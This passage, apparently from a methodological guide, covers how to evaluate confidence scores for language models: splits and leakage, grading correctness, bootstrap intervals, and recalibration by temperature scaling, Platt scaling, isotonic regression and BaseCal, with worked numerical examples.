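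A factual question mainly tests recall, and a model's hidden state may show whether it can recall the fact before it writes anything. In a mathematics problem, a model can make an error at any step, so a score computed before it starts can miss the error.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (*On Calibration of Large Language Models*, 2026) measured the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on five of these datasets. The figures for Qwen3-14B come from Xi and colleagues.

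| Dataset | What it tests | Answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Short text | 72.9% | 65.1% |
| NQ-open | Questions people typed into Google | Short text | 44.0% | – |
| EntityQuestions | Simple facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure | Short text | 26.7% | – |
| PopQA | Similar facts, with a popularity figure for each subject | Short text | – | – |
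| SimpleQA | Facts chosen to be hard for models (accuracy on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA-Verified) | Short text | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Four options | – | 84.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU | Up to ten options | – | – |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in several steps | Number | – | 95.8% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics (accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500) | Number or formula | – | 95.7% |

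When a model gets almost every question right or almost every question wrong, AUROC depends heavily on the few answers in the smaller group. For example, gpt-oss-20b gets about 56 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions wrong and 39 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions right. Some earlier studies dropped datasets whose accuracy fell outside a chosen range. Ghosh and colleagues kept all 30 of their combinations of model and question tier and marked those with accuracy outside 25–80%. Keeping and marking them is better, because users also ask very easy and very hard questions.

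The base rate of correct answers depends on both the model and the dataset. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, Yang and colleagues measured accuracies of 69% for gpt-oss-20b and 21% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Researchers therefore need a pilot run with their own model before choosing datasets.

Changing the dataset often changes both the subject and the base rate of correct answers, which makes a failure hard to explain. If a score fitted on TriviaQA is miscalibrated on GSM8K, the cause may be the arithmetic or the 31-point rise in gpt-oss-20b's accuracy. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two. The model has similar accuracy on TriviaQA (65.1%), the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (67.0%) and AIME (69.1%), so moving among them mainly changes the subject and format. Moving from TriviaQA to SimpleQA-Verified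 mainly changes the accuracy. However, their GPQA and AIME test sets are small, with only 198 and 90 questions. Researchers can also vary difficulty within a dataset, by popularity in PopQA or by level in MATH, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

### Splits

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Training questions | Fit the probe's weights |
| Recalibration questions | Fit the temperature, Platt scaling or isotonic regression for every method; choose layers and prompts |
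| Test questions | Compute the in-domain metrics, once |
| Held-out datasets | Compute the out-of-domain metrics, with nothing fitted or chosen on them |

Recalibrating a probe requires questions that it was not trained on. A linear probe with more weights than training answers can usually fit every answer perfectly, with scores close to 0 or 1. Platt scaling fitted on those answers would not correct the scores, so the probe would stay overconfident on new questions. Raw stated confidence has no trained weights, so it can safely be recalibrated on the probe's training questions.

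All the sampled answers to a question must go into the same split. If a researcher samples ten answers to each question and divides them at random, nearly every test question also appears in the training data. The probe can then score well by memorizing which questions the model gets right.

Reworded duplicates cause the same leak. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) counts a test question as overlapping if the training set contains a paraphrase of it with the same answer. Three annotators searched for these paraphrases by hand because automatic matching produces both false positives and false negatives. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which reproduces the results, 33.6% of test questions in TriviaQA and 32.5% of those in Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, had such a duplicate. If a probe is trained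 on a sample of the training set, that sample would contain only some of the duplicates. Researchers should still search for near-duplicates and remove them, or at least report the results without them.

### Choosing a layer or prompt on test data

Choosing a probe's layer by its test score inflates its reported AUROC. Suppose probes on all 40 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each test estimate has a standard error of 0.035, as with 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified answers. If the 40 errors were independent, the highest estimate would average 2.16 standard errors above the true value, or about 0.83. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have correlated errors, but it still favours the probe over raw stated confidence, which has no layers to choose from. Trying ten prompts for stated confidence and reporting the best test result biases the comparison the other way.

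Held-out datasets can leak in this way even if no test questions are used to choose settings. Xi and colleagues first chose their probe's layer and other settings using validation questions from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions and NQ-open, although the last two were meant to be new datasets. They later repeated the choice using TriviaQA alone. The probe for Qwen3-14B stayed the same, but the probe for Ministral-3-8B, their other reasoning model, moved from layer 21 to layer 20, and its ECE on EntityQuestions rose from 0.024 to 0.043. Its ECE on TriviaQA also rose, from 0.014 to 0.023, so chance may explain part of the change.

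For Qwen3-14B, 40 probe settings had Brier scores within 0.005 of the best on TriviaQA validation data. On EntityQuestions, the worst of these had an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.014 for the setting used. A researcher who looked at EntityQuestions before choosing a setting could report a low ECE that could not have been predicted from the TriviaQA results.

Software bugs can also cause leakage. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' code kept recording activations after the model had begun its answer, so a probe meant to use only the question also received information from part of the answer. They fixed the error and added an automatic test for it.

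Finally, an in-domain test set may differ from its training set. Yang and colleagues train on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and test on those from 2024 to 2026. For GPQA, they test on the "diamond" subset and train on the remaining questions. Both splits are sensible ways to avoid overlap, but the test questions may be harder or easier than the training questions, which may cause some of the calibration error.

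### This answer, or this question?

A language model that samples its text can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish response calibration, which compares a confidence score with whether one particular answer is correct, from capability calibration, which compares the score with μ, the probability that a sampled answer to the question is correct.

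Suppose a model asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture says "Glasgow", the correct answer, in 30% of samples and "York" in 70%, so that μ is 0.3. The ideal score depends on the target:

| Score | Mean squared error against the answer's correctness | Mean squared error against μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for either answer | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 for Glasgow, 0 for York | 0 | 0.21 |

For a score that is the same for every answer to a question, a simple identity links the two Brier scores:

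expected response Brier = capability Brier + average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the variance in correctness between samples, which no question-level score can predict and which can be large. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Yang and colleagues' probe has a capability Brier score of 0.047. They also used the correctness of one sampled answer to predict μ, and the mean squared error of that prediction, 0.054, estimates the variance term. The same probe scores would therefore have a response Brier score of about 0.10, more than twice as high. The difference remains after dividing by the Brier score of a constant prediction, since the Brier skill is about 0.46 for capability and 0.28 for response. Results from different papers are therefore not directly comparable unless the papers use the same target.

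The variance term is the same for every question-level score, so on average both targets rank these scores identically. But grading only one answer per question adds noise. For three models on seven datasets, Yang and colleagues compared a probe, stated confidence and P(True), the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether it can answer the question. They ran 100,000 simulations with one answer per question and recorded which method had the best response Brier score. In six of the 21 settings, that method sometimes differed from the one that ranked first on capability calibration. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened in more than 5% of simulations on only two datasets, MATH-500 (12.3%) and AIME (6.0%). The two leading methods were close on MATH-500, at 0.019 and 0.022, and AIME has only 90 questions. These disagreements are evidence that one answer per question gives a noisy ranking,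 but not that the two targets rank question-level methods differently on average.

The targets favour different methods when a score can depend on the answer, as in the second row of the table. Yang and colleagues did not test this, because all three of their methods use only the question. Xi and colleagues' probe can use the reasoning that leads to each answer, and they trained it on the correctness of individual answers, but it still mostly measures capability. When they compared only answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. On every dataset, this within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the overall AUROC.

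Capability calibration takes more compute to measure. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, which took up to 24 hours per dataset on one GPU. Even then, if the true share of correct answers, μ, is 0.5, its estimate has a standard error of 0.05. With k samples, this noise raises the measured Brier score by μ(1 − μ)/k on average. Subtracting m(1 − m)/(k − 1) corrects for this, where m is the measured share of correct answers. The correction is the same for every method, so it doesn't affect their order.

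Someone deciding whether to publish a finished answer needs response calibration. Capability calibration suits decisions made before the model answers, such as whether to send a question to a larger model.

### Correctness labels

The simplest grader is string matching, which marks an answer correct if it equals a reference answer after minor clean-up, but it rejects many correct answers. Xi and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade 10,000 TriviaQA answers, and it marked 73% correct. When they checked a random sample of 500 of those answers, only 286 (57%) exactly matched a reference answer or a listed alias.

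The error also varies between datasets. According to *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, TriviaQA lists an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question, while Natural Questions lists 1.2. String matching is therefore likely to reject more correct answers on NQ-open, and a score fitted on TriviaQA would look overconfident there even if nothing else changed.

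Model graders do better, but researchers should have people check a sample of their decisions:

| Audit | Grader | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 200 answers from four datasets | Qwen3-32B | 198 of 199 gradable answers |
| Xi and colleagues, the 214 TriviaQA answers without an exact match | Qwen3-32B | 210 of 214 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 200 answers | Four automatic graders | 195 of 200 |

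The first figure makes the grading look somewhat more accurate than it was. Xi and colleagues reviewed by hand only the 34 answers that a string check had flagged, plus ten others, so they would probably have missed any grading error that the string check did not flag. One grader can also be less accurate than the overall rate. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, the grader for mathematical expressions was right on only 90% of the roughly 50 answers it marked, while the other three made no errors.

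Small grading error rates matter most when almost all answers are correct or almost all are wrong. If 66 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it accepts about nine wrong answers, or one in eight of all the answers it accepts.

Grading errors that depend on an answer's style are worse than random ones because they can make a useless score look informative. Suppose 60 of 100 short answers and 60 of 100 long answers are correct, and every short answer gets a confidence score of 0.8 and every long one 0.4. The score carries no information about correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the correct long answers because of their extra words, only 40 long answers are labeled correct, and the AUROC rises to 0.60.

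*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that in existing benchmarks, response length affects both the errors of common correctness measures and some of the confidence scores under test. The product of token probabilities is a likely example, since it shrinks as responses get longer. A probe trained on labels from these measures can also learn to predict length instead of correctness. The paper recommends model graders, which were less sensitive to length and agreed better with people. It also warns against using the same model to grade answers and to score confidence, because shared errors would inflate the result.

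Xi and colleagues use different models for answering and grading, but the grader and one of the tested models belong to the Qwen family. They acknowledge that the errors of the grader and the probe may be correlated. Among the 500 TriviaQA answers, they found one correct answer that the grader had rejected and one borderline answer that it should not have accepted. Correcting both labels left the probe's ECE at 0.036 and raised its AUROC only from 0.9621 to 0.9624. The errors they found therefore had little effect, but errors that a human reviewer would also miss could still have a large one.

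Researchers also need a rule for answers such as "I don't know". Xi and colleagues count them as wrong. This lowers the share of answers labelled correct and improves the results of any method that gives them low scores, which is easy to do. The number of such answers is therefore worth reporting.

### Missing scores

Comparing confidence scores on the same answers requires using the same prompt for every method. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier study for using one prompt style for its stated-confidence baseline and another for its own method. Different prompts produce different answers and accuracies, so such a comparison does not separate the quality of the score from the effect of the prompt.

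Even with a shared prompt, some scores will be missing. In the experiments of Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gave a readable confidence for 98% of its TriviaQA answers but only 72% of its NQ-open answers, while the probe scored every answer on both. They handle the gaps in three ways, which give different ECEs for stated confidence on NQ-open:

| Rule | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Use every answer that has a stated confidence | 0.436 |
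| Use only questions with at least five valid scores out of ten from every method | 0.423 |
| Use all answers and set missing scores to 0 | 0.410 |

Setting missing scores to 0 improves (lowers) the ECE here, probably because many of the unscored answers are wrong and 0 is the perfect score for a wrong answer. The common set avoids this problem but leaves out 310 of the 1,000 NQ-open questions. Those questions may be unusual, so researchers should report the common set's base rate next to that of the full dataset. If a method will be used in practice, they can also test it with the fallback the system would use, such as sending every unscored answer to a human.

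### Combining results across datasets

Suppose a method scores every answer 0.6 on two datasets of equal size, and the model is 90% accurate on one and 30% accurate on the other.

| | Accuracy | Mean score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both pooled | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Macro-average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

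Pooling puts all the answers into one list before computing the metric. The underconfidence on dataset 1 cancels the overconfidence on dataset 2, and ECE falls to 0. A macro-average computes the metric within each dataset and weights the datasets equally, so the error of 0.30 remains. With fixed bins, pooled ECE can never exceed the size-weighted average of the separate ECEs, so pooling can hide miscalibration but not create it. The Brier score is an average over individual answers, so errors don't cancel in this way, although a large dataset will dominate a pooled score.

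The pooled ECE of 0 is accurate for this exact mixture of questions, but the confidence score becomes overconfident if the share of hard questions rises. The macro-average is therefore the better headline figure, as long as each dataset's result appears beside it. However, it gives a noisy result from 90 AIME questions the same weight as a result from 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

Xia and colleagues instead counted how often each method came first on each metric, across 192 combinations of 12 models, four datasets and four prompt styles. No method came first in every combination. A win count gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1, and it can be unfair when methods don't cover the same combinations. Stated confidence exists under only one of the four prompt styles, so it could win at most 48 times.

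### Confidence intervals that resample questions

A paired bootstrap shows how much a difference between two methods depends on which questions happened to be in the test set:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. For each question drawn, keep all its sampled answers, their labels and the scores from both methods.
3. Compute the metric for each method and subtract.
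4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For a macro-average, one resamples within each dataset separately and averages the differences. Xi and colleagues use 5,000 repetitions.

Drawing individual answers instead of questions would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. In the earlier figures for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the total variance of correctness is 0.141, with about 0.087 between questions and 0.054 between samples of the same question. With ten answers to each of 500 questions, treating all 5,000 as independent gives accuracy a standard error of √(0.141/5,000) = 0.005. The correct value is √(0.087/500 + 0.054/5,000) = 0.014, more than two and a half times as large. Sampling unlimited answers per question would lower it only to 0.013, so adding questions is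 a better use of extra effort.

This mistake is common enough that *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, has a function that resamples whole groups of related answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Keeping both methods' scores together in step 2 makes the comparison more sensitive, because some questions are hard for every method and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. If each method's Brier score has a standard error of 0.006, the standard error of their difference would be 0.0085 if the two were independent, but is 0.0038 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The two methods' separate intervals may therefore overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above zero. *Adding Error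 Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both pairing and clustering, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

Bootstrap intervals are less reliable for ECE than for the Brier score. Resampling repeats some questions, which makes each resample noisier than the original data, and noise raises ECE. In one of Xi and colleagues' runs, the probe's ECE on TriviaQA is 0.014 with an interval from 0.010 to 0.026, so the estimate lies near the bottom of the interval. With several methods and many datasets, some intervals for the differences between methods will exclude zero by chance. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison, including those that a researcher might have left out of the report.

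The interval applies to new questions from the same datasets, answered by the same model and scored by the same fitted probe. Including the uncertainty from training requires refitting the probe on resampled training questions. Resampling questions doesn't show how a method would perform on a different dataset. With three held-out datasets, the variation in results among them is the best guide to performance on a fourth.

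## Token probabilities and temperature scaling

To use token probabilities as a baseline, a researcher has to turn the probabilities of many tokens into one score and then use labelled answers to correct that score.

### Scores for multiple-choice answers

When a model answers with a letter, the researcher takes the logit zᵢ of each option's letter at the position where the answer begins and applies the softmax to those letters alone:

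pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The confidence score is the largest pᵢ. This calculation ignores the probability the model gave to tokens other than the letters, so it measures how probable one option is relative to the others. The score can be high even when the model gives all four letters a low probability.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, expected the unnormalised probability of the chosen letter to capture that wider doubt, but found that it mostly reflects whether a model has understood the format. With the prompt they adopted, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the four letters on average, while base models (models before instruction tuning) put only 24% there. With a simpler prompt, the averages were 36% for instruction-tuned models and 59% for base models. Normalising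 over the letters made the scores much better calibrated.

A tokenizer usually has separate tokens for "B" and for "B" with a space before it, and counting only one of them can distort the score. Many interfaces also return only the 20 most probable tokens, so an answer letter may be missing, which can distort the score too. Müller and colleagues avoided missing letters by restricting the model's output to the four answer letters.

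### Scores for free text

The probabilities of an answer's tokens can be combined in several ways. Suppose an answer has five tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.98, 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99. The third token begins a name, and its low probability reflects uncertainty about that name. The last column shows the same answer with ten routine tokens added, each with a probability of 0.99.

| Score | How to compute it | Five tokens | Fifteen tokens |
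|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiply the probabilities | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Length-normalised probability | Exponential of the mean log-probability | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mean probability | Average the probabilities | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The product of the token probabilities falls as a response gets longer, even if the model is confident in every token. In the experiments of Müller and colleagues, responses to MMLU questions averaged 838 tokens, and a response of that length with a probability of 0.99 for each token has a product of 0.0002. The two averages can instead be too high, because the high probabilities of routine words outweigh a low probability for the one token that matters. A researcher can reduce both problems by asking for short answers, or by scoring only the tokens of the final answer.

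None of the three scores distinguishes uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its wording. If a model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 0.50, "Glasgow, Scotland" 0.30 and "the city of Glasgow" 0.15, the total probability for the city is 0.95, but the product of the token probabilities for "Glasgow" is 0.50.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, avoids the wording problem by asking about the answer's meaning. The researcher shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of "true" as the score. Yang and colleagues used a variant that asks before the model has answered. P(True) requires one more pass through the model, and because the score is a softmax over two options, it has the same faults as multiple-choice scores. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared P(True) with the mean token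 probability for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Averaged over the fifteen combinations, both had an ECE of 0.37, which is too high for either to be used as a probability without recalibration.

### Temperature scaling step by step

1. Put a set of labelled questions aside for calibration. Run the model on them and store the logits of the options, along with the correct option. Log-probabilities serve equally well, because they differ from the logits by a constant that cancels in the softmax.
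2. Divide all the logits by a temperature T, apply the softmax, and compute the log loss, which here is the average of −ln p for the correct option.
3. Find the T that minimises the log loss. Viewed as a function of 1/T, the loss has no false minima, so any one-dimensional search will do.
4. Freeze T.
5. Divide the logits of each test question by the same T, apply the softmax and take the largest probability as the score.

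Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number T. A T above 1 lowers the top probability, and a T below 1 raises it. The model's answers stay the same because the division never changes which option has the largest logit.

With two answer options, the best temperature T can be calculated by hand. Suppose every answer has log-odds of 3, a score of 0.953, but only 80% of the answers are correct. Log loss is lowest when the score equals the accuracy, and the log-odds of 0.80 are ln 4 = 1.386, so T = 3/1.386 = 2.16. More labeled answers make this estimate more precise. With 100 answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and one standard error either side gives temperatures from about 1.8 to 2.6. With 1,000 answers, the range is 2.04–2.29.

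For free-text answers, a researcher can apply T in two places. The first method divides the token logits by T at every position, recomputes the token probabilities and combines them into a score, which requires logits for the whole vocabulary. The second combines the original token probabilities into a score and then divides its log-odds by T, which requires only the probabilities of the written tokens. The two methods give different scores, so a paper should state which it used. Tan and colleagues do not specify their method.

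### Fitting to log loss or to ECE

Guo and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised log loss, whereas *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* chose the one that minimised ECE. The experiment used a four-option version of SimpleQA, with wrong options written by a small language model. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. Its ECE was lowest at a temperature of 4.1, where ECE was 0.046 and AUROC was 0.90.

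Minimising ECE can select a worse temperature, even when ECE is the metric to report. Suppose a model assigns log-odds of 4 to half its answers, 70% of which are correct, and log-odds of 1 to the other half, 40% of which are correct.

| Method | Scores of the two halves | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.98 and 0.73 | 0.307 | 0.320 | 1.066 |
| T = 12.4, fitted to ECE | 0.58 and 0.52 | 0.000 | 0.239 | 0.672 |
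| T = 5.86, fitted to log loss | 0.66 and 0.54 | 0.089 | 0.236 | 0.664 |
| Platt scaling | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.000 | 0.225 | 0.642 |

At T = 12.4, both halves fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The first half is underconfident by 0.12 and the second is overconfident by 0.12, so their errors cancel and ECE is zero. The temperature fitted to log loss gives a higher ECE but a smaller average gap between score and accuracy, 0.089 instead of 0.12. ECE also jumps when scores cross bin edges, which makes it harder to minimize, and the best temperature can change with the number of bins.

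None of this shows that a temperature of 4.1 was a bad choice for GPT-4o. Refitting the temperature with log loss on the same 1,000 questions would take seconds and would show whether the objective mattered. Log loss is the better default, and anyone who fits to ECE should also report the Brier score, because fitting to ECE cannot make the Brier score misleadingly good in the same way.

### What one temperature cannot do

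Dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. A two-way score above 0.5 therefore stays above 0.5 however large T is, and with m options the top probability never falls below 1/m. This becomes a serious limit on hard datasets. Suppose a model is right on 7% of its answers, about the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA-Verified, and that every answer has a score of 0.9. The best a temperature can do is push every score towards 0.5, which still overstates accuracy by 43 percentage points. (Scaling the token logits of free text does not have this limit, because the softmax there covers the whole vocabulary and the floor is close to zero.)

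Platt scaling removes the limit by adding an offset to the log-odds ℓ of the score:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aℓ + b)))

Temperature scaling of a single score is the special case with slope a = 1/T and offset b = 0. In the example, the log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.07 are −2.59, so a slope of 1 and an offset of −4.78 move every score from 0.9 to 0.07. The log loss is then 0.25, compared with 0.69 at a score of 0.5.

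The offset is useful on easier datasets too. When a researcher fits a and b by minimizing log loss, the average new score on the calibration set equals the accuracy there. Fitting only a temperature doesn't guarantee this. In the two-halves example, accuracy is 0.55, but the scores at T = 5.86 average 0.60. Platt scaling matches the accuracy of both halves exactly because it fits two numbers to two groups.

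For a single score, neither method changes AUROC, as long as the Platt slope is positive. *Causal Evidence* states the same of temperature scaling in general, but with more than two options it need not hold. Take two questions with these option logits:

| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, −20, −20 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.618 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.948 | 0.711 | 0.469 |

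The second question has the higher score at T = 1 and the lower one at T = 2. The order reverses at T = 1.82, where both scores are 0.75. Small probabilities count for more at higher temperatures, and the second question has three plausible alternatives while the first has one. Whether the reversal helps depends on which answer is correct, so researchers should recompute AUROC after scaling a multiple-choice score.

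### Instruction tuning and the case against scaling

Müller and colleagues tested whether token probabilities remain informative after instruction tuning. They ran up to 20 open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google. Many came in families of a base model, an instruction-tuned version and sometimes a reasoning version, which let the researchers follow the effect of each training stage. The first experiment used the softmax over option letters on 25,316 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the school science test ARC, the graduate-level GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

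Instruction-tuned models tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer letter. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence because the scores are nearly identical as well as too high. A few Mistral models were exceptions. Calibration was generally worse in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, but the difference varied. ECE was higher on the mathematics questions and GPQA than on MMLU.

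Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral gave polarised probabilities, while the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models spread their probability more and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models consider several options before settling on one, and suspect that unpublished differences in training are the reason. The Magistral result is the least reliable because the model seldom finished its reasoning. Müller and colleagues had to cut it off, append a sentence saying that a letter would follow, and measure the probabilities after that.

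Müller and colleagues argue that a larger temperature would not help these models. They think polarisation reflects very large gaps between the top logit and the rest, and that once the gaps are that large, differences in their size are mostly noise. They did not fit a temperature to test this.

Temperature scaling can lower scores even when large gaps between logits have pushed them close to 1. In a two-option question, gaps of 12 and 20 give scores of 0.999994 and 0.999999998, and dividing the gaps by 10 lowers the scores to 0.77 and 0.88. The researcher does have to store the logits, because the second score rounds to exactly 1 in single precision and the gap can't be recovered from it. A more serious problem arises if answers with large gaps are correct no more often than answers with small ones. A temperature can then still bring the scores down to the average accuracy, but neither it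 nor any other recalibration can make them separate right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC on the logit gaps would show which of these is the case, and the answer probably varies by model and task. GPT-4o is also heavily tuned, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on four-option trivia. Tan and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU from 0.107 to 0.031. Both results come from tests of knowledge. Müller and colleagues found the worst calibration on tasks that need reasoning, where the claim remains untested. This argument is not a good enough reason to leave temperature scaling out of a published comparison.

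### Answer frequency

In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues moved from single letters to 685,000 long responses. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote ten responses to each prompt, with reasoning, on seven datasets (they added the science questions of SciQ, the word problems of SVAMP and the college-level problems of SciBench). For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, which removes the preference for particular letters. They compared four scores:

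| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer frequency: the share of the ten responses that reach the same answer | The best calibrated; accuracy rose clearly with the score |
| P(True) | Close to 1 for many answers in several models; little relation to correctness |
| Stated confidence | A few high values; little relation to correctness, except partly in reasoning models such as gpt-oss |
| Claim-conditioned probability: the product, over tokens, of how much probability goes to alternatives with the same meaning | Close to 0 for long responses |

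Ghosh and colleagues also found that answer frequency, or sampling agreement, had the best Brier score. It avoids the problem of different wordings because it compares final answers, and it avoids polarisation because the model reasons afresh for each response. It can still fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. It also needs ten responses per question, which averaged 2,400 tokens each on GPQA, and free-text answers require a way to decide which ones mean the same thing.

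Some of these results are hard to apply elsewhere because of the study's design. Judging options one at a time changes the base rate, so a model that called every option incorrect would be right 75% of the time on a four-option question. Müller and colleagues also compared raw scores without recalibrating them, although recalibration could not have fixed the weak relation they report between P(True) and correctness. One of their measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which gives a bin with a handful of answers the same weight as one with thousands. This correlation is especially noisy for P(True) because its polarised scores leave most bins nearly empty.

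### Isotonic regression and input-dependent temperatures

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming that one smooth curve fits all scores. It sorts the calibration answers by score and merges neighbouring groups where accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose four equal groups, from lowest score to highest, have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method gives both their average, and the fitted values are 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. Like Platt scaling, isotonic regression can map a score of 0.9 to 0.07.

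Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more labels. Each step of the fitted function depends only on the answers within it, so with a few hundred labels the function fits noise. Steps at the ends often have an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1, and a single exception in the test set then makes log loss infinite. Merging different scores into one step also creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Platt scaling is safer with a few hundred labels, and isotonic regression is worth trying with several thousand.

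Another extension replaces the single T with one that depends on the input. For example, a small network might learn to assign a temperature of 3 to chemistry questions and 1 to geography questions. A chemistry answer with log-odds of 3 would then fall to 1, below a geography answer that stays at 2. Input-dependent temperatures can therefore improve AUROC, which a fixed temperature cannot do for a single score. Tan and colleagues cite several such methods but do not test them. If the network takes hidden states as input, the method is an internal-state method, and researchers should compare it with probes rather than count it as an output baseline.

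| Recalibration | What it fits | Can it map 0.9 to 0.07? | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one score | One number | No | None |
| Temperature, several options | One number | No | Can change it |
| Platt scaling | Slope and offset | Yes | None if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data support | Yes | Slight, through ties |
| Input-dependent temperature | Weights of a small network | No, for a two-way score | Can change it |

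### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If instruction tuning damages calibration, the base model may still give a better confidence score. Tan and colleagues found this on TriviaQA for three model families. In the Olmo 2 family, whose developers published each intermediate version, calibration worsened from stage to stage. The ECE of the mean token probability was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 in the final version.

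BaseCal has two forms, and neither uses correctness labels. BaseCal-ReEval passes the question and the tuned model's answer through the base model and averages the base model's probabilities for the answer's tokens. This requires a second model in memory. BaseCal-Proj avoids that by training a linear map from the tuned model's last hidden state to the base model's, on up to 10,000 questions. It then applies the base model's output layer to the mapped state. BaseCal-Proj is an internal-state method because it reads hidden states, whereas BaseCal-ReEval needs only log-probabilities from the base model.

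These are the averages over the three models and five datasets:

| Score | Uses correctness labels | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | No | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| P(True) | No | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| BaseCal-Proj | No | 0.186 | 0.235 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | No | 0.164 | 0.223 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.087 | 0.201 |

BaseCal halves the calibration error without using labels, but temperature scaling had a lower ECE than both forms of BaseCal in 12 of the 15 combinations. Temperature scaling's advantage is largest on the harder datasets. Depending on the model, BaseCal-ReEval has an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.23 to 0.32 on Natural Questions, so the base model's probabilities are far from calibrated on Natural Questions. BaseCal is most useful to someone who has no labels, or whose labels come from a different dataset.

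Two of the three combinations in which temperature scaling did not win are on MMLU, and the temperature scaling baseline was probably too weak there. Tan and colleagues include DACA, an earlier method that also fits a single temperature, but does so without labels, by matching the base model's probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, DACA reached an ECE of 0.070, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.226. For Olmo 2, the figures were 0.056 and 0.171. A fit with labels should not do that much worse than one without them if both divide the same logits. Either the two methods scaled different quantities or the search for the temperature using labels went wrong.

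BaseCal-Proj also has settings that someone without labels cannot choose reliably. Replacing the linear map with a three-layer network cut Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.139 to 0.050, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.039 to 0.153. A training loss based on the angle between hidden states improved all three models on MMLU but gave ECEs above 0.5 on TriviaQA.

### Which baseline to include

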